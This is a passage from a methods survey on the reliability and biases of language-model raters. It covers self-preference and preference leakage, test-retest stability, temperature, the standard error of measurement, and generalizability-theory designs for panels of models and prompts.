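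This counts against the idea that later training makes models, at least small ones, strongly prefer predictable text. No model rated stories from its own family, so the result doesn't show whether models favor their own family's writing. Every pair also mixed stories from different training stages, so the researchers could not tell whether models preferred predictable text or the writing of a particular stage.

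The question's wording had a larger effect. When asked which was better, every model usually chose an intact story over a copy with its words in random order. When asked which was more creative, all five trained models failed this check, and one chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Anyone using a panel to rate vividness or originality should run a similar check before interpreting the panel's preferences.

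### Tastes passed on through training data

Models from different families can still be related, because developers often train a new model on text from an older one, sometimes another company's. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rater favours a model trained on its text, which they call its student. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, and the three original models then compared the students' answers to new questions.

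The preference leakage score is based on two raters and the student model each one taught. For each student, it measures the percentage by which the student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two raters. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other rater, its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The score is the mean of the two students' percentages.

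With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student model. Scores were high only in pairs that included Gemini, so Gemini may have been responsible for most of the bias. This is uncertain because the score averages the favouritism of two raters. GPT-4o and Llama may also have had such similar preferences that comparing them would not reveal the favouritism of either.

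For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers then varied how closely the raters were related to the models that produced the training data:

| Relationship between rater and source of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the rater's text | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

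The second row poses the biggest problem for panel design, since the preference was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. One of the two figures is for using the same prompts in both rounds of training, and the other is for using different prompts. Mixing other text into the training data reduced the effect, but the researchers found no safe threshold. A panel with one model from each developer could therefore include a teacher of the model it is rating, and most developers do not publish enough about their training data for a researcher to check.

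Recognition does not seem to explain this preference. The raters identified their students' answers at about chance or worse, although a small trained text classifier matched answers to the three students with 82.4% accuracy. The students' text contained traces of their teachers, and a rater could respond to those traces without recognizing whose text it was.

Style accounts for some of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Preference leakage was also stronger for subjective questions, such as those about writing, than for mathematics, which suggests that ratings of feelings may also be vulnerable.

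### A taste that all the raters share

A varied panel can dilute the preferences described so far because they differ between raters, but a general preference for model-written text is harder to deal with. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), later published in *PNAS*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five models choose between products, research papers and films based on short descriptions. One description of each item came from a person and the other from one of the same five models. All five models chose the product that GPT-4 had described between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

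Because the same five models wrote and chose, the data can also show whether each one preferred its own descriptions. In October 2026, Żatuchin reanalysed 21,828 of the choices with this formula:

*share choosing the model's text = overall mean + writer's appeal + chooser's liking for model text + own-model premium + noise*

The own-model premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. It was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. To see how easily chance could produce the overall figure, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one.

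Żatuchin found no own-model premium and simulated the experiment with premiums of different sizes to check whether the study could have detected one. The test would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time and one of 3.4 points 80% of the time, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Models and people differed by 41 to 59 points in how often they chose GPT-4's product descriptions, so any own-model premium was much smaller than the effect of the taste the models shared. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

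The simulations suggest that adding models is a more efficient way to detect a premium than adding choices. With five models and 200 choices for each combination of writer and chooser, a study of one kind of item would detect a 5-point premium 66% of the time. Raising the number of choices per combination to 3,000 increases this to 85%. Using eight models with the original 200 choices increases it to 86% and requires far fewer choices in total.

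The result does not contradict the lifts of 3.4 to 8.4 points in *Who Judges Matters*. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same developer, and one pair is too few to test family preference. The comparisons also differed. Awuni and colleagues compared one model's text with another's, where a slight preference can decide the winner. In the earlier experiment, the alternative was always a person's text, and the shared taste may have decided most choices regardless of any preference between models.

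Averaging scores from different developers' models does not cancel a bias that all the models share. If every model scores model-written text about a point too high, the panel's average will also be about a point too high, and only a comparison with human readers can reveal this.

Studies that compare people's accounts of their feelings with models' accounts are the most vulnerable to this bias, because the raters' shared preference for model-written text could produce the entire difference in scores. The size of the risk for intensity ratings is unclear, because the five models were choosing a product, paper or film, and a description can make something more appealing without making it seem more intense.

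### Source and style in descriptions of emotion

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on emotional text. They audited EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people watch a video of someone expressing an emotion and choose the better of two model-written descriptions. Model raters then predict which description people chose. The audit used 1,625 pairs of descriptions from seven models.

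Even with the writers' names hidden, a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified with 99.5% accuracy which of the seven models had written a description, compared with 14.3% for guessing. People also preferred some sources much more than others, with win rates from 32% to 79%. Always choosing the source with the higher win rate matched the human choice in 66% of pairs.

Yang and colleagues then built a predictor that used only each description's length and source. It scored 65.8 on a measure of accuracy for which guessing gives about 50. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human choices scored 66.5 when given the descriptions, and one that also received the video and sound scored 66.8. The text, video and sound therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with length and source alone.

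In 552 pairs, people preferred the description from the source with the worse record. The trained raters still chose the source with the better record in 63% to 80% of these pairs. A model that had never seen the human choices did so in 64%, so it had not learned this preference from this benchmark. Some of these apparent mistakes may be sound judgements, because each human choice came from a single person and some were probably careless.

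A source's good record could reflect better descriptions as well as a more attractive style, and the audit cannot separate the two. Yang and colleagues do not conclude that people judge emotional descriptions by style alone. Their result does weaken the common practice of validating a panel by its agreement with readers. People and models leaned towards the same sources here, unlike in the choices between products, so a panel could agree well with readers without having judged what any single description says.

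Researchers can test whether a panel favours text that resembles its own output by comparing descriptions from the same writer. For example, readers might rate one of model X's descriptions of grief a 3 and another a 6. Both have model X's style, so a panel that scores them differently must be responding to something else. Yang and colleagues also recommend controlling for length, collecting several human judgements per pair, and reporting results separately for cases where readers preferred the usually weaker source.

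## Asking the same model again: test-retest stability

Model C gave D2, the description of numbness, a 6, but it might give a 5 if a researcher sent the same prompt again. Test-retest stability is how closely a model's scores repeat when it rates the same items again under the same conditions. The lower the stability, the less a researcher can trust the small differences described so far. A model that scores its own descriptions 0.2 points higher than expected may favour them, or its scores may vary by that much between passes.

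### What can change between identical requests

Random sampling is the most obvious source of change. A setting called temperature controls how freely the model draws each word or digit from its probabilities. If digit *i* has probability *pᵢ* at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all digits j)*

In the earlier example, model C's probabilities for D2 were 0.30 for a 5, 0.55 for a 6 and 0.15 for a 7. Lowering the temperature concentrates them on the 6:

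| Temperature | Score of 5 | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Chance that two passes match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A model that reasons in writing makes hundreds of these draws before it reaches the score. The same model may end at 6 if an early sentence describes the numbness as shock, or at 3 if that sentence describes it as an absence of feeling.

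The last row of the table holds only in theory, because the computation can vary. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Commercial services process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied options the model picks. If a model gives a 2 and a 6 almost equal probability for D2, its score can move by four points.

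Several researchers have seen temperature-zero scores vary but did not establish why. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, ran GPT-4o mini at temperature zero with a fixed seed, a number that makes random draws repeatable. The scores still changed between runs, and the researchers note that OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs under those settings. Yagubyan attributes similar variation to rounding and batching without testing either. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, suspects that requests went to more than one serving system but could not confirm this.

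Over weeks or months, the model itself may change. A developer can attach an existing name to a new version, and a researcher who uses only the name may not notice. Dated versions reduce this risk. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) identifies the exact version of Claude Haiku 4.5 used, dated 1 October 2025. Default settings can change too. Anthropic's interface has a setting that restricts each draw to the most likely words, up to a given total probability. Its default was 0.999 in April 2024 and became 0.99 in 2025, according to *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026). The same request, with this setting left at its default, would have used different sampling in the two years.

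Repeats made within a few days cannot detect later changes to the model or its settings. To check for them, a researcher can keep a fixed set of descriptions and have the panel score it again whenever a study resumes. A shift in the average score larger than the usual difference between passes would suggest such a change.

Test-retest stability is measured by repeating an identical request, so changing the order of the items or the wording of the prompt is a different test. In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, 13.6% of choices differed from the model's own majority choice, but the order of the two answers was random in each trial, so a preference for the first answer also counted as inconsistency. At temperature zero, choices on one question still split 50–50. A deterministic model that always picked the first answer could produce that split, so the result is weak evidence that the model's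 computation varies between runs.

Wording had a separate effect. Yagubyan tested a second prompt with the same meaning on ten questions with both models, and the majority choice changed in 5 of the 20 cases. A researcher who rewords a prompt between passes therefore cannot treat the resulting differences as noise.

### Why published figures differ so much

The studies report anything from near-random repetition to almost perfect stability. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found some of the lowest values. They ran three models with downloadable weights three times each at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs:

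| Model | Checking a summary for factual errors | Choosing the better of two chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Stability depended on both the model and the task. Even Qwen3, the most stable model, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Using up to ten runs did not significantly change alpha, as expected, because alpha measures agreement between single runs regardless of how many there are.

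The same models also scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had good test-retest reliability for coherence and factual consistency but very poor reliability for fluency. One possible reason is that most of the summaries were fluent, leaving few real differences to detect. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not test this explanation, and wonder whether the task is poorly defined for people as well.

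Much of the range comes from how close a call each item is. On about half of the 29 questions in Yagubyan's study, an average of only 2.9% of a model's choices went against its majority answer. On the other half, the average was 23.6%. Two runs disagree with each other more often than one run departs from the majority. If a model picks one answer 86% of the time and the other 14%, two runs will differ 24% of the time, because either run may give the less common answer.

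Yagubyan also had the two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, score each answer separately 50 times at a temperature of 1. The ICC for a single run was 0.58 for the older model and 0.77 for the newer one. Scores typically varied by about 0.6 points on the 10-point scale. Nearly all the answers were good and averaged above 9, so this noise was large compared with the differences between them.

Schreiber and Goldstein's much higher figures come from very different material. They studied models that become harmful after narrow training, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score how harmless a model's sentence completions were, from 0 to 10. To check the rater, they chose 100 completions with about equal numbers of low, middling and high scores. Over three runs at temperature zero, 94% of the completions received the same score every time, and the ICC was 0.977.

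Even a noisier rater could get an ICC that high, because the completions' scores are so spread out. Suppose a set of items has a standard deviation of 3 points and the rater has the 0.6 points of noise that Yagubyan measured. The ICC is then 9 / (9 + 0.36), or 0.96. Claude Haiku 4.5's standard deviation per completion averaged only 0.09 points, but the ICC would hardly reflect that difference, so the share of identical scores and the typical change in points are more informative here.

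Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will give the same scores again. In Kim's study, a model copied images of tables into HTML and repeatedly revised the result, and a model rater scored each version from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did both the copying and the scoring in the main experiment. Across three scoring runs at temperature zero, only 68.6% of scores were identical.

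A 101-point scale leaves more room for small changes than an 11-point one, so that percentage is not directly comparable with the 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the finer scale does not explain why the order of the versions was also unstable. Kendall's W for repeated rankings was 0.36. Three unrelated rankings average 0.33, so if the 0.36 also comes from three runs, the order was close to random. The versions of a table were often nearly identical, and slight changes in score were enough to reorder them.

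A panel's ICC for descriptions of feelings may be close to Schreiber and Goldstein's if the descriptions range from mild unease to terror. If they are 20 accounts of grief written to the same instructions, small changes in the ratings between passes may reorder them much as they reordered Kim's tables.

### Four recent models and fifteen counselling experts

The most relevant evidence comes from Kiuchi and colleagues, who studied recent models on a subjective task with a 1–5 scale. They used 18 counselling sessions in Japanese about problems at work, in which language models played both counsellor and client. GPT-4 Turbo conducted six sessions with a one-line instruction to be supportive and six with a structured prompt that told it to reflect twice on what the client had said before asking a question. Claude 3 Opus conducted the remaining six with the structured prompt.

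Four models rated every session three times in June and July 2026, at their highest reasoning settings and with half-points allowed. Each score came from a separate request. The models scored five qualities from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor helps clients express their own reasons for changing. "Cultivating change talk" means encouraging those reasons, and "softening sustain talk" means not reinforcing the client's arguments for staying as they are. The other three were partnership, empathy and overall quality.

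Fifteen counselling experts rated the same sessions without knowing which system had produced them. Eleven had at least ten years' experience. Each session received between eight and ten expert ratings. The table shows the ICCs, which count differences in severity as error:

| Quality | One expert | Average of 15 experts | GPT-5.5, one run | Gemini 3.5 Flash, one run | Claude Opus 4.8, one run | Fable 5, one run |
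|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The expert and model columns measure different things, so the models' much higher figures don't show that they are more reliable than a single expert. For empathy, the expert figure of 0.20 measures agreement between different people, while Fable 5's 0.93 measures the model's agreement with itself. A fair comparison would need the same expert to rate a session again, perhaps weeks later, and none did. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks don't record how well people repeat their own ratings either.

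Averaging the experts' ratings made them much more reliable on every quality except softening sustain talk. The published figures for the average assume that all 15 experts rated every session. With the typical nine ratings per session, the formula for averages gives a reliability of about 0.69 to 0.76 for the other four qualities and 0.22 for softening sustain talk. The experts' averages are therefore a usable but imperfect standard for comparing sessions.

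Ratings of softening sustain talk were the least stable for all four models, and the experts hardly agreed on this quality. The simulated clients rarely resisted or hesitated, so the counsellors had little to soften and the sessions differed little on this quality, which lowers the ICC.

A model's ICC can be low even when its scores change little between runs. Claude Opus 4.8's ICC of 0.33 for softening sustain talk is the lowest model figure in the table, but the published means and standard deviations imply that its scores typically varied by only about a quarter of a point between runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash's partnership scores varied slightly more, by about 0.3 points, but their ICC was 0.95 because they differed much more between sessions than between runs.

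With 18 sessions, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8's 0.33 runs from 0.05 to 0.63 and overlaps the intervals of the other three models. The data do not show which model was most stable on that quality.

### A repeated score can be a repeated bias

High stability did not bring the models closer to the experts. For each session, Kiuchi and colleagues averaged a model's three scores and subtracted the experts' average. These are the mean differences in points on the 1–5 scale:

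| Quality | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | +0.73 | +0.83 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Softening sustain talk | +1.18 | +1.50 | +0.93 | +0.99 |
| Partnership | +0.76 | +0.46 | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Empathy | +0.99 | +0.69 | +0.42 | +0.62 |
| Overall quality | +1.53 | +1.93 | +1.17 | +1.37 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were almost equally stable on partnership, with ICCs of 0.92 and 0.90. On average, though, GPT-5.5 scored the sessions 0.76 points above the experts, while Claude Opus 4.8 matched them almost exactly. The two models' repeated scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

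Averaging Fable 5's three overall scores raised their reliability from 0.81 for a single run to 0.93, but the average was still 1.37 points above the experts'.

A constant excess would at least leave the order of the sessions intact. The overall scores for the three kinds of session show that the order changed as well:

| Rater | GPT-4 Turbo, one-line instruction | GPT-4 Turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
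|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

The experts rated GPT-4 Turbo's counselling sessions 0.83 points higher with the structured prompt than with the one-line instruction. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, scoring the same sessions, rated those with the structured prompt almost half a point lower. More runs would only have made the models' opposite result look more certain.

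The reasons the models gave with their scores suggest a cause. The models often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly conversation and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained of premature advice and shallow attention to emotion. GPT-5.5 sometimes mentioned formulaic wording or limited emotional depth but still gave a high score.

The instructions may also have contributed to the gap in ratings of overall quality. The models' prompt focused on the counsellor's attitudes and reserved the lowest score for counsellors who blame clients or impose opinions on them. A polite but unskilled counsellor could score well on that scale. If the experts used a broader idea of quality, the models' repeated ratings were consistent but partly measured something different.

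The experts' average is an imperfect standard because the experts had no shared training in using the scales. But each average difference draws on 162 expert ratings, so noise in single ratings cannot explain a gap of more than a point.

The three models that Kiuchi and colleagues tested at both reasoning levels had similar overall gaps at each, but some individual scores moved noticeably. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's excess on overall quality was 0.83 points at the lower setting and 1.17 at the higher one. Researchers should therefore keep the reasoning setting fixed between passes and should not expect more reasoning to remove a bias.

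The variance formula from earlier sections explains why stability and accuracy can separate. Within one model, severity is the same on every pass and cancels out. If *I* is the variance between items, *V* the variance of the model's own views of particular items, and *N* the noise, then

*agreement of one model with itself = (I + V) / (I + V + N)*

*agreement between two models = I / (I + V + N)*

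The model's own views count as signal in the first formula and as error in the second. In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, *I*, *V* and *N* accounted for 56.7%, 14.3% and 7.8% of the variation. One model would therefore agree with itself at about 0.90 and with another model at about 0.72. These figures leave out differences in severity, which would further reduce agreement between models. Errors that all the models share are part of *I*, so they raise both figures.

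In a direct comparison, Dalerci and colleagues also found that scores varied less between runs of one model than between different models. They had GPT-4o mini repeat its ratings of 200 outputs per task ten times, and separately compared it with Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for the same output had a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05 between runs and 0.10 to 0.22 between models. Each model applied its own standard consistently. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score for faithfulness to a source on 90% of the outputs. It tended to reject an answer unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, whereas Llama accepted reasonable inferences.

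Claude Haiku 4.5, the almost perfectly stable rater in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, gave very different scores from a second model, GPT-4.1-mini. Their scores for the same 100 completions differed by an average of 2.27 points on the 0–10 scale, and Krippendorff's alpha between them was 0.63. GPT-4.1-mini scored 81% of the completions at 0 or 10, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The same caution applies to majority votes over repeated runs. Yagubyan found that the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time on average, and describes the remaining outcomes as incorrect, though they are only departures from the model's own usual choice. If a model prefers the worse answer in 45 of 50 runs, a majority vote will reliably pick the worse answer.

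### What temperature zero gains and loses

Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate sampling, which makes results easier to reproduce. In Yagubyan's comparisons, the share of choices that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. But the benefit can be small. When Schreiber and Goldstein raised Claude Haiku 4.5's temperature from 0 to 0.3, its scores changed by 0.21 points on average.

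Scoring at temperature zero hides the model's uncertainty. Model C would give D2 a 6 on every pass, even though that score had a probability of only 0.55. It would also give a 6 on every pass to a description for which that score had a probability of 0.99. At a temperature of 1, D2's repeated scores would vary more than the other description's.

Temperature zero can also change the score. The average of many sampled scores for D2 would approach 5.85, which is close to 6. But if a description had a 0.51 probability of scoring 2 and a 0.49 probability of scoring 6, the sampled average would approach 3.96, while temperature zero would return 2 every time and hide the nearly even split between two readings.

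It is less clear whether temperature zero makes ratings less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of using each model to find factual errors in summaries, with human labels as the standard:

| Model | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
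| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance. But performance fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with a single run, no more than the standard deviation between runs of the same model. The gains from a majority vote, 1.2 to 2.5 points, are better evidence for their conclusion. Voting helps only if the runs can differ, so switching off sampling loses most of this benefit.

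Some systems do not let researchers set the temperature. Kiuchi and colleagues could not set it for Fable 5, which they reached through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and they kept the developers' defaults for the other three models. When the temperature cannot be set, researchers have to measure the noise by repeating the ratings. When it can, one run at zero gives a repeatable score but does not show how likely the model was to give a different one. Measuring that requires either the model's probabilities or several runs with sampling on.

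## What a single pass of ratings supports and what repeated passes add

Suppose model C gives D2 a 6 and another description a 5. Whether that gap means anything depends on how far a single score typically falls from the average the model would give over many passes. Psychometricians call this distance the standard error of measurement (SEM):

*SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)*

If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across items and a test-retest reliability of 0.8, the standard error of measurement is 1.2 × √(1 − 0.8), or 0.54 points.

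The difference between two scores contains noise from both, so its standard error is √2 times as large as a single score's, or 0.76. Noise alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.5 points, only about 5% of the time. Scores are whole numbers, so two single scores have to differ by at least 2 before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Model C's 6 and 5, for example, could easily come from equally intense descriptions. The same limit applies to two scores for one description, such as those from before and after an edit.

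The SEM includes only the errors reflected in the reliability figure, and test-retest reliability reflects only noise between passes. A researcher who wants to know whether another model would also place D2 higher needs the reliability between models. If that were 0.6, the SEM would be 0.76, and the two scores would have to differ by at least 2.1 points. The SEM is also an average over items. D2 has two plausible readings, so its scores probably vary more than those for panic in a crowd.

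### Averages over many items

Most studies report averages over many descriptions, where noise largely cancels. With 100 descriptions, the noise in the average is 0.54/√100, or about 0.05 points. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, shows the same effect on a larger scale. It used one model to score 9,045 answers from each of three other models, five times each. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got different scores on different passes, but no model's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

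*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how much overall scores and individual verdicts changed when a comparison of two systems was repeated. GPT-4.1, by then an older model, compared the systems' answers to 500 questions, in both orders and at temperature zero. Three runs of the whole evaluation gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the questions changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. From the first run to the second, 56 questions moved towards one system and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out.

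An average this stable can still be too noisy to rank systems with similar scores. On a leaderboard of 28 systems, Yorke's three runs placed the same system 11th, 7th and 11th. Dalerci and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their average scores was about as large as the usual gap between neighbouring systems. They recommend reading such rankings as broad tiers.

Combining repeated passes does not remove bias. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (Lin, Jin and Min, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score 300 students' analyses of a Mozart sonata, with totals from 4 to 20. The study ran each of three prompting methods three times. When the prompt contained worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the median of the three runs was on average 1.73 points below the teachers' score. When the prompt supplied reference material instead, it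 was 1.79 points above. Using the median instead of the first run hardly changed the ICC with the teachers, which went from 0.657 to 0.656 for the first method and from 0.525 to 0.541 for the second.

The third method combined five answers within each run. Its average score was almost the same as the teachers', and its scores repeated almost perfectly between runs (ICC 0.99). But they had the lowest correlation with the teachers' scores (about 0.55), because the model scored some essays much too high and others much too low. A correct average and high test-retest reliability therefore don't show that the score for any one essay is right.

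### Splitting the error by source

Passes, prompts and models each add error to the ratings. Generalizability theory estimates the size of these errors and how much using more passes, prompts or models would reduce them. The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, here the items, and then which conditions could acceptably have been different, such as the prompt wording, the model and the pass. Every model then scores every item several times with each wording, and a statistical model estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

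The second step, called a decision study, uses these variances to predict the reliability of designs that the researcher has not tried. With *p* prompts, *m* models and *r* passes, the generalizability coefficient is

*G = I / (I + Q/p + V/m + W/(p × m) + N/(p × m × r))*

*I* is the variance between items. *Q* is the variance from changes of wording that affect some items more than others, and *V* is the variance from differences in how models score particular items. *W* covers effects specific to one combination of item, prompt and model, and *N* is noise. The number of passes divides only *N*, so repeating passes reduces only noise. An extra model reduces *V*, *W* and *N* together, because it adds its own item-specific differences as well as new noise.

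Like ICC(3,k), *G* excludes severity from the error. The related dependability coefficient adds the severity of prompts and models to the error, so it suits studies that use the scores' absolute level.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with entirely simulated data. In it, 120 learners of English ask a professor for more time on an assignment. Three models score the appropriateness of each request from 0 to 5, in five passes with each of four wordings of the same instructions, which gives 7,200 scores. Kishore set the sizes of the errors in advance, so the example shows how the method works and what it can reveal, but not how large these errors are in real models.

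| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Items (*I*) | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Models' views of particular items (*V*) | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Noise (*N*) | 0.108 | 6.7% |
| Combinations of item, prompt and model (*W*) | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Prompts' effects on particular items (*Q*) | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Severity of prompts and models | 0.139 | 8.6% |

Krippendorff's alpha between passes ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 for the 12 combinations of model and prompt, so a researcher who used one model and one prompt, and checked only whether the scores repeated, would conclude that they were very reliable. Like any test-retest figure, this alpha counts *V*, *Q* and *W* as real differences between items. The generalizability coefficient counts them as error, so it is lower, at 1.089/1.475, or 0.74, for one pass with one model and one prompt.

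| Prompts | Models | Passes | Calls per item | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Five passes with one model raise the coefficient by only 0.04, and under the formula an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.80. Three models with one pass each give a higher coefficient than five passes with one model, and they need fewer calls. With four prompts and three models, repeating every rating five times adds 0.01.

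These projections are only as accurate as the variance estimates they use, and three models are too few to estimate some of those variances well. The 95% interval for the variance in severity between models was 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write, and either reporting such intervals or limiting the conclusions to the models in the study.

### A bias that passed every reliability check

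Kishore also had the simulated models, but not the simulated human raters, give higher scores to longer requests. The average over four prompts and three models still correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The two averages also had almost the same mean, partly because Kishore had shifted the models' scores to match. By the usual standards, the models agreed with the human raters at least as well as the human raters agreed with each other.

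The length bias appeared only when Kishore subtracted the human score from the models' score and tested whether the difference depended on length. The models gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length (about 10 words). All three models had this bias, so it became part of *I* and made the scores look more reliable.

A study of emotional descriptions could run the same test for length and for the number of emotion words if it had human scores for at least some items. Kishore warns that if the models spread their scores more widely than people do, anything related to the quality being rated will seem to cause a bias. Adding the human score to the regression guards against this.

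### What real ratings add

Real data can give very similar figures. With the variances from Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, the formula gives 0.72 for one model and one pass, 0.78 for one model and five passes, and 0.89 for three models with one pass each. These figures do not include any effect of the prompt's wording.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* adds a source of error that the simulation lacks. Seven models, all now old, scored two stories and two emails by each of 30 students of Chinese to measure the students' writing ability. With one model and one text, the coefficient was 0.39 for stories and 0.29 for emails, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for one trained human rater. When the researchers measured only how consistently the models ranked students on a given text, the models' coefficients rose to 0.54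 and 0.65.

The gap was widest for emails because a student who did well on one email often did less well on the other. With the study's variances, averaging all seven models' scores for one email would give a coefficient of 0.41, while averaging one model's scores for two emails would give 0.44. A researcher who wants to measure how intensely a person feels grief, rather than how intense one description is, should therefore collect a second description before adding more models. The study had no repeated passes, so it can't show how much of the disagreement between models was noise.

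To measure noise, Anand had nine models score answers from up to 59 AI systems on a scale of 0 to 5 in three runs, since a single run can't show how much scores vary between runs. He then used the results to find the best way to divide a fixed number of calls among questions, models and runs when comparing systems. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, the best design was 30 questions, four models and one run. With 1,080 calls, it was 108 questions, ten models and one run. A single run was best for every number of calls he examined, so repeated runs were useful for planning a study, but calls in the study itself were better used on more questions or models.

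*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same for ratings of whether chatbot answers were safe. Three models rated 141 answers. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and differences in how they rated particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Noise between repeats contributed less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three models instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

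When the number of calls is fixed, more repeats also mean fewer items. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves that adding items reduces the uncertainty due to differences between items, while adding repeats reduces only the noise of the calls. Messing tested this with multiple-choice questions that have known answers. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that used the same number of calls mainly on new questions.

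### When repeated passes pay

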